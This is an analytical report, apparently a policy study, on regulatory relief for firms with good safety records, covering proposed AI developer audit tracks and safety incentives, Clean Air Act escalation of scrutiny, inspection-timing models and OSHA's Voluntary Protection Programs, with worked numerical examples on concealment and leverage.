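| Risky firm | 2 + 0.6 × 40 = 26 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |

Each firm picks the cheaper track, so the safe firm chooses A and the risky firm chooses B. Any audit penalty between 30 and 60 would lead to the same choices. Below 30, the risky firm would also choose A and risk the penalty. Above 60, the safe firm would switch to B because being penalized by mistake would cost it too much.

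Now suppose the auditor can judge how a firm trains its models but not how thoroughly it tests them, so testing effort is hidden. Each firm can spend 3 on additional testing that lowers its chance of an incident by 0.1. This prevents harm of 4 on average, so the public would like both firms to do it. The risky firm on Track B will do the testing, because it saves 4 in penalties at a cost of 3. The safe firm won't, although the menu sorts it correctly onto Track A, because firms on that track pay nothing for incidents.

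The regulator could charge firms on Track A for incidents, but the charge would have to be at least 30 to make testing worthwhile. The safe firm would then spend 8 before any audit penalties: 2 on compliance, 3 on testing and an average of 3 on incident charges. On Track B it would spend only 7, including testing, so it would leave Track A and the sorting would fail. An auditor who could see the testing would solve the problem without charging for incidents.

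Limited liability creates another problem. If neither firm can lose more than 15, Track B costs the safe firm 3 and the risky firm 7.5. If the penalty for failing an audit is also capped at 15, Track A costs them 3.5 and 11 respectively, so both choose Track B. Neither does the testing, because it would save each firm only 1.5. The regulator could still separate the firms by lowering the audit penalty to between about 9.2 and 10, but it would have to know the numbers very precisely.

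According to the summary, hidden actions complicate the menu, and some companies, such as startups still learning about their own systems, don't know how risky they are. A company that wrongly believes it is safe will choose Track A in good faith. Even so, Fryer's proposal has an advantage over the bills above, because it makes the light track unattractive to companies that expect to fail a serious audit, as long as they have enough to lose.

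### Rewards in place of relief

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) to leave existing rules mostly unchanged and add rewards. He argues that Washington currently has little interest in mandates but might accept incentives, which impose no compliance costs and could improve safety methods in time for stricter laws later. Most of his rewards, unlike regulatory relief, would not reduce the public's protection.

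He proposes four kinds of incentive. Developers would get a tax credit for AI safety research, modeled on the credit that encouraged drug companies to study rare diseases. Businesses and individuals that subscribe to certified AI services would get a tax reduction of perhaps 10 percent of what they pay, which would also influence foreign developers that want American customers. Companies that demonstrate "safety leadership" would get priority in government contracts, faster security clearances, access to government data and streamlined regulatory compliance. Of all these rewards, only streamlined compliance is regulatory relief in the strict sense. A presidential medal and a public leaderboard would give prestige to the best safety work.

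Bad outcomes play only a minor role in this scheme. In *Racing to Safety*, the companion paper on taxes, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety projects. Part of the reward would then depend on safety, although a company could lose no more than the benefits it had received.

Arbel concedes that companies relabeling ordinary research as safety work to collect the tax credit is a real concern, since studies have found that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. He replies that the credit would come with audits, and that developers already have all the incentive they need to improve capabilities. He therefore argues that it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, particularly if discovery would damage their reputation.

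This is a better response to the concern that the credit would speed up dangerous research than to the concern that it would waste money. A company could claim the credit without an elaborate scheme, either for work it would have done anyway or by describing a dual-purpose project as a safety project. It would gain money whether or not it spent that money on capabilities. The public would then fund the credit without getting more safety work.

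Arbel argues that a laboratory seeking prestige cannot consistently fake the technical achievement needed to top a leaderboard or impress its peers. He points to the Voluntary Protection Programs of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose members fly a special flag and have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages, though workplaces must already have a good safety record to join. Peer recognition is probably harder to fake than a tax return. A leaderboard is easier to game, because companies can aim at whatever it measures, as car makers did with the air bag tests that Coglianese describes.

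Even a prize awarded honestly would reward work that people outside the company can see. A company could publish an excellent method for detecting deception in its models, deserve a prize for it, and still cut short the testing of its next release. Arbel hopes that prizes would strengthen the people inside companies who care about safety, so that they would insist on testing even when no one was watching. That may happen, but it depends on company culture, and his evidence comes more from nuclear power and aircraft carriers than from AI.

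The research organization RAND consulted experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. Its *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that they were not strongly optimistic that the measures would lead companies to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and that they became more skeptical during the exercise that most of the measures were feasible. Incentives to find and disclose risks were one of the two categories they considered most promising. Such incentives would reward a developer for revealing a problem, whereas regulatory relief that depends on a clean record gives it a reason to hide the problem.

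## Environmental enforcement: fewer inspections for plants with clean records

Pollution regulators often decide how closely to watch a plant by looking at its record. Economists took an interest in this practice because it might explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are so rare and fines so small that breaking the rules would often save money in the short run. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, suggested that these firms comply because a plant caught breaking the rules is watched more closely in later years, while one already under scrutiny can return to lighter monitoring by complying.

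### How a record creates leverage

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) restates Harrington's model. An agency divides plants into a light group, with few inspections and low fines, and a heavy group, with more inspections and higher fines. If inspectors catch a plant in the light group breaking the rules, the agency moves it to the heavy group. If they find a plant in the heavy group complying, the plant has some chance of returning to the light group. Law or politics limits the fine, so the agency cannot raise it enough to make every plant comply. Many American states, for example, cap fines for environmental violations at a figure such as $5,000 a day. In the model, an inspection shows without error whether the plant is complying at that moment.

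Suppose compliance costs a plant 1 per period and the plant has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it counts a cost next period as nine-tenths of the same cost today.

| | Light group | Heavy group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection each period | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fine for a violation | 0 | 1.5 |
| Result of an inspection | A violator moves to the heavy group | A complying plant returns to the light group half the time |

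A complying plant in the heavy group therefore returns with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per period. The expected fine there is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is less than the cost of compliance, so a plant that looked only one period ahead would never comply.

Now consider a plant that breaks the rules in the light group and complies in the heavy one. Write V for its total expected cost from now on, discounted, with a subscript for the group it is in:

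V_light = 0.9 × (0.8 V_light + 0.2 V_heavy)

V_heavy = 1 + 0.9 × (0.25 V_light + 0.75 V_heavy)

The plant's expected cost is about 3.56 in the light group and 5.54 in the heavy group, so moving to the heavy group costs it 1.98. Complying in the heavy group costs 0.25 more per period than the expected fine, but it gives the plant a 0.25 chance of returning to the light group, which is worth 0.9 × 0.25 × 1.98, or about 0.45. The plant therefore complies. If it broke the rules in the heavy group too, it would never leave and its expected cost would be 7.5.

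Economists call this effect leverage. In the example, it makes an expected fine of 0.75 enough to get a plant to comply if compliance costs it less than about 1.35. Plants with higher costs never comply. If the light group also had a small fine, plants with very low costs would comply in both groups.

Over the long run the plant spends 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.25), or about 44 percent, of its time in the heavy group, and it complies only then. Relief in this model is a temporary move to the light group, which the plant values because it can break the rules there. The agency gives up compliance in the light group to get it in the heavy group.

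Leverage does not always use inspections efficiently. The agency in the example makes 0.33 inspections per plant per period. It could get the same 44 percent compliance with 0.30 if it ignored five plants in every nine and inspected the other four with probability two-thirds, which would raise their expected fine to 1. Leverage needs fewer inspections than this simpler scheme only if the agency chooses the inspection and return chances well. With inspection chances of 0.07 and 0.45 and a return chance of 0.0875, the agency needs only 0.24 inspections to keep compliance at 44 percent.

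Leverage also works only if the plant puts enough weight on the future. If the discount factor in the original example were below about 0.65, the plant would value the prospect of escape too little to keep complying. A plant that expects to close soon is in roughly that position.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University, who chose whether to comply under the same inspection chances as in the example. In the version with leverage, compliance cost 200 and the expected fine in the heavy group was only 150, but a student found complying in an inspection there had a 0.9 chance of returning to the light group. The model predicted that students would never comply in the light group and always comply in the heavy one. They actually complied 11 percent of the time in the light group and 63 percent in the heavy one. Clark and colleagues had earlier found rates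 of 12 and 75 percent in a similar experiment. People do respond to leverage, but less sharply than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan explain this by arguing that people choose the more profitable option more often than the other, but not every time.

Other economists have questioned how much the model explains. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration*, points out that Harrington assumed identical firms whose compliance costs the agency knows, and shows that his results may not hold without those assumptions. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, offer a different explanation for high compliance despite low fines, in which an agency tolerates violations in some places to get more compliance in others. The pattern therefore does not prove that an agency is using leverage.

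### When careless plants can also return

In Harrington's model a plant leaves the heavy group only after an inspector has confirmed that it complies, so a plant that breaks the rules there can never leave. Suppose the agency relies instead on an outcome, such as a period without a spill, which a careless plant sometimes achieves by luck. The fines stay the same and a complying plant still returns with probability 0.25, but a careless plant now returns with probability s. Compliance raises the chance of escape by only 0.25 − s, and it pays when

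0.9 × (0.25 − s) × 1.98 ≥ 0.25.

This holds as long as s is no more than about 0.11. Above that, the plant breaks the rules in both groups, and compliance falls from 44 percent to zero. In an industry whose plants have different compliance costs, the fall would be more gradual, starting with the plants whose costs are highest.

Careless plants must therefore return less than about 44 percent as often as careful ones. This standard is demanding enough that the audit from the earlier example of an AI developer narrowly misses it, at 44.4 percent against a limit of 43.9. Of the tests in that example, only the audit combined with the record of frequent incidents would keep the plant complying.

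The agency can make up for a weaker test by letting plants leave the heavy group sooner, since leaving sooner is worth more to them. If every plant in the heavy group returned after a single period without a frequent incident, careful plants would return with probability 0.8 and careless ones with probability 0.5. Compliance would then be barely worth its cost to a plant. But plants would spend only 20 percent of their time in the heavy group, so overall compliance would be less than half of what it was. If the test is based on rare disasters, even letting plants return after a single period without one would give them only about a thirtieth of the gain needed to make compliance worthwhile.

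Noise matters less when the regulator can observe the outcome continuously. *Dynamic Incentive Regulation of Diffuse Pollution* (2018) considers farms, mines and fracking sites whose runoff can't be traced to its source. The regulator sees only total pollution, which also varies with the weather, and the law limits how much the regulator can charge a firm at any one time. In the paper's solution, firms pay a constant tax and receive rebates after periods of low pollution. In effect, each firm has a running score that moves with the pollution readings, and the firm earns a rebate when its score reaches a set level.

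Such a scheme can work without inspections because many weak signals together can show whether a plant is taking care. Suppose care lowers a daily reading by a fifth of its standard deviation, and the random variation is independent from day to day. One reading is almost no evidence of care, but care lowers the average of a hundred readings by twice that average's standard deviation. The regulator still has to trust the readings, and the method does not work for a disaster that may never happen, because there are no repeated readings to average.

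### Evidence from the Clean Air Act

The best evidence that escalation works in practice comes from the Clean Air Act, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces together with the states. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that without escalation, pollution damages would rise by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same, or fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep damages the same.

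The data described in Blundell and colleagues' working paper (2018, revised 2019) cover 107,705 plants in the seven most polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. The EPA placed each plant in one of three categories and most closely scrutinized "high priority violators", which had especially serious or repeated violations.

| Status | Chance of an inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter | Chance of a recorded violation per quarter |
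|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

A plant could leave high priority status only by resolving all of its outstanding violations. One Texas refinery entered that status in 2011, after workers mistakenly closed a valve and caused a benzene leak. In 2012 it had another small release, similar to earlier ones, and paid double the fine. It left in 2013, after two investments in pollution control. Across the data, no high priority violator left without having invested in the previous quarter. Of those that had invested, 49 percent returned to full compliance within the quarter and 26 percent became regular violators. Blundell and colleagues inferred a few of the investments from plants' exits, but took most from separate records. The EPA was thus close to Harrington's ideal, since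 a plant could not leave just by going a quarter without an accident.

To estimate the effect of escalation, they model a plant that is out of compliance as deciding each quarter whether to invest in pollution control, comparing the cost of investing with the inspections, fines and stigma it can expect if it waits. From the timing of actual investments, they infer how much plants care about each of these. Assuming all plants have the same costs, they estimate that plants treat an investment as equivalent to a fine of $480,000, and a quarter in high priority status as equivalent to a fine of $10,900, on top of any actual fines. They then simulate what plants would do under other rules.

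The main simulation keeps total fines constant, but regular and high priority violators pay the same fine if they are in the same industry and region and have similar potential for harm. High priority status carries no stigma. In the working paper, whose estimates differ slightly from the published ones, the share of plants in high priority status rises from 1.3 to 30 percent, and average damages rise from $1.51 million to $3.97 million per plant per quarter. The standard error on damages is about $1 million, so the effect is large but its exact size is uncertain.

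Most of the effect depends on differences between plants. When Blundell and colleagues assume that all plants have the same costs, damages rise only from $1.54 million to $1.87 million, or by 21 percent. The regulator cannot see which plants find pollution control expensive. Escalation lets plants with low costs make repairs while fines are still small, and reserves large fines for plants that don't. A uniform fine that raises the same total is too small to make the remaining plants stop polluting. Variation in costs is the main reason to use escalation in this case, so Raymond's objection to Harrington's model doesn't mean that escalation fails when costs vary.

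The study gives much stronger support for treating plants with bad records more harshly than for treating plants with good records more leniently. The simulations change the fines and the stigma but keep the chance of an inspection in each status unchanged, so they cannot show what would happen if inspectors visited compliant plants less often. Blundell and colleagues measure how quickly plants fix known problems, and their simulations leave out most hidden effort. Plants in compliance make no decisions in the model, because investments at that stage did not seem to prevent later violations. The data also omit small improvements in how a plant operates, and the model rules out concealment by assuming that a plant and its regulator learn of a violation at the same time.

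Escalation also has diminishing returns. Doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce damages by less than 3 percent. In 2014 the EPA narrowed the criteria for high priority status and abolished a watch list of violators that had been slow to fix their problems.

Cason and Gangadharan cite studies of other industries that fit the same pattern. Helland found that inspectors checked American pulp and paper mills more often for one or two quarters after catching a violation. Eckert found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly.

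### What the agency stops seeing

An agency that grants relief by inspecting less also has weaker evidence for deciding whether to renew that relief. In the worked example, inspectors take an average of five periods to catch a cheating plant in the light group, compared with two in the heavy group. A plant that always cheats has a 33 percent chance of going undetected for five periods in the light group, but only a 3 percent chance in the heavy group. Five clean periods therefore multiply the odds that a plant complies by about 3 in the light group and by 32 in the heavy group. These figures assume perfect inspections. If inspectors sometimes missed violations, a clean record would be even weaker evidence of compliance.

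The same problem affects the Clean Air Act figures. A compliant plant has an 8.5 percent chance of being inspected each quarter, or about one inspection every three years. Recorded violations are 29 times as common among high priority violators as among compliant plants, but inspectors also visit the violators nearly five times as often. The extra inspections must explain some of the gap, but they would account for a factor of five at most, even if inspections were the only way to discover a violation. An agency that counts years without a recorded violation will include many years in which nobody checked. Inspections that find no violations are better evidence, and basing relief on them would at least make the agency keep inspecting.

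An agency can grant so much relief that it depends on the firm for nearly all its information. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, had increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight".

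### Random or scheduled inspections

An agency can sometimes make fewer visits without losing deterrence if it times them well. The best timing depends on what an inspection reveals.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm whose quality is either high or low and changes from time to time. Effort makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An inspection publicly reveals the firm's current quality but not its effort, so a firm that works hard can still get a bad result. The agency imposes no fines. The firm makes an effort because a good reputation is profitable, and the agency looks for the cheapest inspection policy that sustains this effort at all times.

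If the agency inspects only to motivate the firm, it should do so at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. Under a fixed schedule, the firm has a strong reason to work just before an inspection and a weak one just after. Suppose a repair made today has a 90 percent chance of lasting each month. If inspections come every ten months, a repair made right after one has only a 35 percent chance of lasting until the next. If the agency has a 10 percent chance of inspecting each month, which also averages one visit in ten months, the repair has a 47 percent chance of lasting until the next inspection, whenever the firm makes it. A fixed schedule would need an inspection every seven months to give the firm as much reason to work just after an inspection.

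Scheduled inspections are better than random ones when the agency mainly wants information, for instance to find a hazard before it causes a disaster. Soon after an inspection, the agency still has a good idea of the firm's quality, so another visit would teach it little. An agency that wants both to motivate firms and to learn about them should give each firm it has just inspected a fixed period without inspections. When that period ends, it should inspect some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

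Such a holiday is a form of relief, but it differs from placement in Harrington's light group. Firms keep up their effort during the holiday because its effects last until the next inspection. This limits how long the holiday can be, and if the effects fade quickly, a holiday may not be possible at all. Every recently inspected firm gets one, although its length may depend on the result. The agency grants it because it has fresh information about the firm, which a long clean record under light inspection does not provide.

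In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) model an agent working on a project that can end in a breakthrough or a breakdown. The principal ends the project if an inspection shows that the agent has shirked. In the simplest version, an inspection always reveals any past shirking, so the agent can't hide months of neglect with a last-minute effort. This removes the usual objection to a fixed schedule. If work mainly brings breakthroughs, fixed intervals are best.

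Random inspections are best when work mainly prevents breakdowns, as safety work does. A careless firm may have a breakdown before the inspector arrives, so it worries less about inspections that are far off. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of a breakdown each year, a careful firm has none, and the agency can make only one inspection. If the inspection comes at the end of the second year, the careless firm has a 25 percent chance of reaching it without a breakdown and then failing it. If the agency instead tosses a coin to choose between the end of the first year and the end of the third, that chance rises to 31 percent, even though the average inspection date is the same.

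This advantage nearly disappears when breakdowns are rare. With a 0.02 chance of a breakdown each year, the two plans differ by only about 0.02 of a percentage point. The main remaining reason to use surprise inspections against rare disasters is therefore that firms could prepare for an announced visit, which matters only if preparation can change what inspectors find.

Ball and Knoepfle also allow for imperfect inspections, in which shirking leaves evidence only some of the time. If evidence appears at rate d, a firm that has shirked for a time t passes with probability e^(−dt). With d at 0.1 per month, a firm passes 90 percent of the time after one month of shirking and 30 percent of the time after a year. A second inspection soon after the first adds little, because little new evidence can have accumulated. The agency should therefore leave a gap after each visit, and if inspections are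 very imprecise, it should return to a fixed schedule even for work that prevents breakdowns. The model assumes that a careful firm always passes, which is a more favorable assumption about inspectors than Varas and colleagues make.

Both models assume that the agency can commit to a plan, an assumption that Achim and Knoepfle drop. In their model, an inspection reveals whether the firm is complying at that moment, which the firm has already reported truthfully, so the agency is tempted to save money by skipping the inspection. A firm can tell when the agency misses a scheduled inspection, but it can't easily tell whether the agency has stopped making random ones. Predictable inspections are therefore the best the agency can do. Achim and Knoepfle suggest making random inspections credible by having one body plan them and another carry them out, with public records of both.

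### Fewer but more precise checks

None of this work gives much support to the usual reason for relief, that a firm deserves fewer checks the longer its record stays clean. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022) comes closest to supporting it. In its model, a principal employs an agent at a fixed wage and can buy signals of any precision about the agent's current effort, though more precise signals cost more. The principal's best plan is to watch for bad news and dismiss the agent as soon as it arrives. As the agent's clean record grows longer, bad news becomes rarer, and it is stronger evidence of shirking when it does arrive.

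The main reason is that an agent with a long clean record has more to lose. Under the one-period model's condition, if care costs 3 and the agent stands to lose 10, the probability of bad news must be at least 0.3 higher for a careless agent than for a careful one, for example 0.4 rather than 0.1. If the agent stands to lose 30, a difference of 0.1 is enough, for example 0.105 rather than 0.005. With those probabilities, the principal hardly ever dismisses a careful agent by mistake, and bad news is 21 times as likely if the agent is careless, compared with 4 times in the first example.

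An agency that followed this plan would replace frequent routine visits with occasional thorough investigations, rather than just visit less often. It would also have to take away something very valuable because of a single bad result, even though that result may be wrong. Wong's principal can end the relationship for good, but most regulators can only return a firm to ordinary oversight. What the firm has to lose therefore stops growing once it has full relief, and the agency then has no reason to keep relaxing its checks.

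### Paying firms to disclose hazards

Inspections are expensive partly because the agency is looking for problems the firm already knows about. Relief for clean records makes this worse by giving firms a reason to hide problems, as some employers hide injuries. Shouqiang Wang, Peng Sun and Francis de Véricourt propose rewarding firms for reporting problems rather than for having clean records. In their model, summarized in ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018), equipment failures or natural causes produce hazards at random. Only the firm knows when a hazard has occurred, and it gains by operating as usual for as long as it can.

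The solution combines inspections at regular intervals with a reward for disclosure that starts high after each inspection and falls to zero by the next. The reward can be a payment or a reduced penalty, and the firm still has to clean up. Suppose a firm gains 2 for each month it hides a hazard, and inspections are twelve months apart. The reward could start at 24 and fall by 2 a month. A firm that discovers a leak after three months can collect 18 by reporting it at once, or gain 18 by hiding it until the next inspection. Each month of delay gains the firm 2 but lowers the reward by 2, so a slightly larger reward makes immediate disclosure the better choice.

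The scheme depends on the assumption that hazards are not the firm's fault. Suppose instead that a firm can spend 3 on care, which lowers the chance of a hazard between inspections from 0.5 to 0.2. If hazards are equally likely in any month, the average reward is 12, so a careless firm collects 3.6 more in rewards on average than a careful one and also saves the cost of care. Cleanup costs would reduce this advantage, but the rewards alone would favor firms with more hazards.

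Achim and Knoepfle show that an agency can use reduced penalties to encourage both care and honesty. In their model, the firm's hidden effort affects how often it falls out of compliance. When it does, it pays a fine, but the fine is smaller if it reports the problem early, and inspections then stop until it reports that it is complying again. If an inspection shows that the firm has lied, it pays the largest possible fine. The firm is therefore always worse off with a problem than without one, and it can expect to be even worse off if it hides the problem. This requires the largest fine to be big enough, so the scheme works less well for firms that could do more damage than they can pay for.

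## Workplace safety: exemption from routine inspections for low injury rates

Since 1982, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has exempted some workplaces from routine inspections through its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) if they have low injury rates and a thorough safety program. A weakness of the injury-rate test is that employers keep the injury records themselves, so a site can lower its reported rate by omitting injuries instead of preventing them.

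### How a site joins

OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) sets out the current rules. To join at the main level, called Star, a site calculates two injury and illness rates for the past three calendar years. One covers all recordable cases per 100 full-time workers, and the other covers only cases that led to time off, restricted work or a job transfer. Both must be below the national average for the site's industry in whichever of the last three published years is most favorable to the site.

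The site must also have spent at least a year running a full safety management system that includes hazard assessments, training and a real role for workers. Any union must support the application or at least not oppose it. The site can't have an open OSHA investigation or a willful violation upheld in the past five years.

OSHA then sends a team, which may include safety specialists from other member companies. The team recalculates the injury rates, checks the logs against accident and first-aid reports, walks through the site, and interviews workers in private. The team, not the employer, chooses whom to interview. If the team finds hazards, the site has up to 90 days to fix them. OSHA can use the team's findings for enforcement only if the site refuses to correct a hazard and the head of the agency agrees. This limit on enforcement gives managers some reason to be open with the team,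 as a reward for disclosing hazards would.

The injury test is much less reliable for small sites. Suppose an industry averages 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, injuries occur independently, and a site is 50 percent more dangerous than average. With 1,000 workers, the site would almost never pass the test on its total injury rate. With 100 workers it would pass 12 percent of the time, and with 25 workers 34 percent. OSHA also lets many small sites use the best three of the last four years, so that one or two unlucky injuries don't disqualify them. This raises the 25-worker site's chance of passing to 60 percent, and raises the chance for a site of the same size that is half as dangerous as average from 83 to 96 percent. The safer site is then only 1.6 times as likely to pass as the more dangerous one, compared with 2.4 times under the ordinary calculation.

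As the program grew, the share of sites with fewer than 100 workers rose from 28 percent in 2003 to 39 percent in 2008, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Voluntary Workplace Safety Program Needs Oversight, Says Study* (2009).

### What members gain, and how they lose it

OSHA takes members off its lists for programmed (planned) inspections. Inspectors still come after a complaint, a death or another serious event, and they can still issue citations. The exemption therefore removes the visits most likely to find a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone or prompted a complaint. Members also get a flag, a plaque and public recognition, which may matter more than the exemption to a site that OSHA would rarely have inspected.

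In place of routine inspections, an evaluation team returns after 30 to 42 months and then every three to five years. Each February, the site sends OSHA its injury figures and an evaluation of its own safety system. The 2026 manual, which took effect in June, adds an "Elite" level for sites with at least 15 years of Star status. These sites can go seven or eight years between evaluations if they have met stricter conditions for the past five years, including no work-related deaths and injury rates below the industry average every year. OSHA made the change partly to save staff time. After 25 years, a site can choose "Emeritus" status and have no more evaluations, but OSHA then puts it back on the routine inspection lists.

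If either of a site's three-year injury rates is no better than the industry average in any of the three comparison years, the site must agree to a plan to reduce that rate within two years. OSHA can remove the site if the plan fails.

OSHA responds faster to a death. Within 30 days of the report, it suspends the site's active status and asks the site to take down the flag. If inspectors find that the death was work-related and issue citations, the regional office must meet the site's managers and decide whether to seek the site's removal. A site that OSHA removes after a death must wait three years to reapply, but one that withdraws to avoid removal can reapply one year after the enforcement case closes. A site's membership after a death depends largely on what inspectors find, as in Holmström's idea of investigating after a bad result.

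The program has shrunk since its 2010 peak of 1,720 federal sites, a figure given in *VPP level of engagement in mid-2014* (Johnson, 2014). Johnson reports that David Michaels, then head of OSHA, cited budget constraints. OSHA's *Current Federal and State-Plan Sites in the VPP* (2019) lists 1,398 federal sites and another 732 in state-run programs. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs*, an evaluation of injury rates for 2024, covers 1,056 participants under federal jurisdiction, with about 331,000 workers. OSHA hopes its two new levels for long-standing members will free up staff to admit and support more sites.

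### Half the industry's injury rate

According to OSHA, members at fixed sites outside construction had total injury rates 53 percent below their industries' averages in 2024, and rates of more serious cases 59 percent below. Supporters of the program, including Arbel, cite figures like these. But a site needs a below-average rate to join as a Star member and generally to stay one, so members would compare well with their industries even if the program had no effect on safety.

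Luck can produce part of the gap when sites join. Suppose many sites with 100 workers are equally dangerous and each averages 2 injuries a year. About 45 percent will have fewer than six injuries in three years and pass the test. Those sites will have recorded 36 percent fewer injuries than average.

This kind of luck doesn't last, so it can't explain why sites that joined long ago still had low rates in 2024. They may have been safer than their competitors all along, or they may record fewer of their injuries. Others may have left when their rates rose, which would lower the average rate among the remaining members. The program may also have made sites safer by prompting managers to improve their safety systems to qualify. A comparison with industry averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but OSHA still describes the difference as 3,605 injuries that members "avoided" in 2024.

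A better study would follow sites from before they applied and compare them with similar sites that didn't join. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) that OSHA had not assessed the program's effect on injury rates. OSHA had hired a consulting firm to study the program's effectiveness after an earlier GAO recommendation, but a flawed design and low response rates made the results unreliable. OSHA officials accepted this criticism but had no plans for another evaluation.

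In 2024, 479 of the 1,006 fixed sites outside construction recorded no injuries or illnesses. The 1,006 sites have 306 workers on average, and OSHA's figures imply roughly three recorded cases per site. A site with exactly three expected cases would have only about a 5 percent chance of a year without any. Many of the 479 are presumably much smaller or safer than average, but under-reporting could also produce zeros. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the federal catalog lists the *Voluntary Protection Programs* dataset as not public for privacy or security reasons.

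### When hiding an incident is cheaper than preventing it

The one-period model at the start of the report assumed that the regulator sees every incident. Now suppose the firm can hide one. If it reports the incident, it loses relief worth R. If it hides the incident, its expected loss is the concealment cost, h. This is the chance of being found out times the penalty, plus the cost of hiding. Because the firm can choose, an incident costs it only the smaller of R and h.

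A careful firm now expects R − q0 × min(R, h) − c, and a careless one expects R − q1 × min(R, h). Taking care is worthwhile when

min(R, h) × (q1 − q0) ≥ c.

If h is larger than R, this is the same as the earlier condition on R. If h is smaller, increasing the relief gives the firm more reason to hide incidents without making it more careful.

In the example with frequent incidents, care costs 3 and lowers the chance of an incident from 0.5 to 0.2, so an incident has to cost the firm at least 10 for care to be worthwhile. Suppose hiding an incident costs 1, and a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of being discovered, which brings a penalty of 25. The concealment cost is then 0.2 × 25 + 1 = 6, and the firm will hide an incident rather than lose more than that. Care therefore saves the firm at most 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, which is less than the 3 it costs, so no amount of relief will make the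 firm careful.

| Relief (R) | Concealment cost (h) | Does the firm take care? | Does it report incidents? | Actual incidents per period | Reported incidents per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 6 | No | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 15 | Yes | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 15 | Yes | No | 0.2 | 0 |

With a concealment cost of 6, raising the relief from 5 to 12 reduces the firm's reported incidents from 0.5 to zero but does not prevent any incidents. A regulator who saw this drop might conclude that the scheme had worked. The careless firm with relief of 12 also files the same reports as the careful one with relief of 20.

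The regulator can do more by raising the cost of concealment. Increasing the penalty from 25 to 45, or the chance of discovery from 20 to 36 percent, would raise that cost to 10, and relief of 10 would then be enough. Larger relief can help a little if a firm that is caught also loses its relief, because the firm then risks more by hiding an incident. In the example, each extra unit of relief would add only 0.2 to the concealment cost, so the relief would have to be worth 20. Even then, the firm would take care but hide any incidents that still occurred.

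Some injuries are much easier to hide than others. American employers must report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and a hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24. A death is hard to hide, and a site that fails to report one can lose its VPP membership. It is much easier to leave a sprained wrist out of the log or classify it as first aid. This is a problem for any regulator that relies on outcomes, because the incidents common enough to provide useful evidence tend to be the easiest to hide.

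Workers may also hide injuries from their employer, particularly if the company passes the reward on to them. Suppose a company pays each member of a 20-person crew $100 for a month without an injury. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs the other 19 a total of $1,900. *Growth in VPP tails off*, an article in the safety managers' trade magazine ISHN, lists suspicion of such incentive programs among the reasons unions have long opposed VPP. Unions also object to the exemption from inspections.

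OSHA allows members to pay such bonuses only if they can show that the bonuses don't discourage reporting. It prefers that companies reward workers for reporting injuries, near misses and hazards. Evaluation teams interview the person who keeps the injury log, and OSHA can remove a site for falsifying its data. It removes a site automatically if a whistleblower case ends in certain findings against the employer. These measures make hiding injuries riskier, but a team visits only once every few years and can miss an injury that nobody wrote down.

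GAO found broader evidence of hidden injuries in another 2009 report, *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process Could Improve the Accuracy of Worker Injury and Illness Data*. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners it surveyed said that company officials or workers had asked them to provide insufficient treatment to hide or play down an injury. The survey was not limited to VPP sites, so it doesn't show whether members hide more injuries than other employers. Members have an additional reason to hide injuries, but they also face closer checks of their records.

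### Deaths at member sites

Deaths are hard to hide, so they offer a better test of how OSHA treats members with bad outcomes. GAO looked at the 30 member sites that had fatal accidents between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's VPP files contained no record of action by the program's regional staff after the deaths. Inspection files showed that some sites had violations related to the deaths, and one had seven serious violations. Some sites that no longer qualified as exemplary stayed in the program. GAO also found that OSHA's national office lacked the internal checks needed to ensure that regions ran the program consistently.

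In 2011, Chris Hamby of the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, reported similar problems in the series *Model Workplaces*. He found that at least 80 workers had died at VPP sites since 2000 and inspectors had identified serious violations in at least 47 of those cases. Many of the sites kept their membership.

GAO's 30 sites amount to about five a year in a program with more than a thousand, and even a careful site can have a fatal accident, so these deaths don't show that VPP sites are more dangerous than other workplaces. The more serious failure was that the staff who ran VPP did not use the violations inspectors found after the deaths to reconsider a site's membership.

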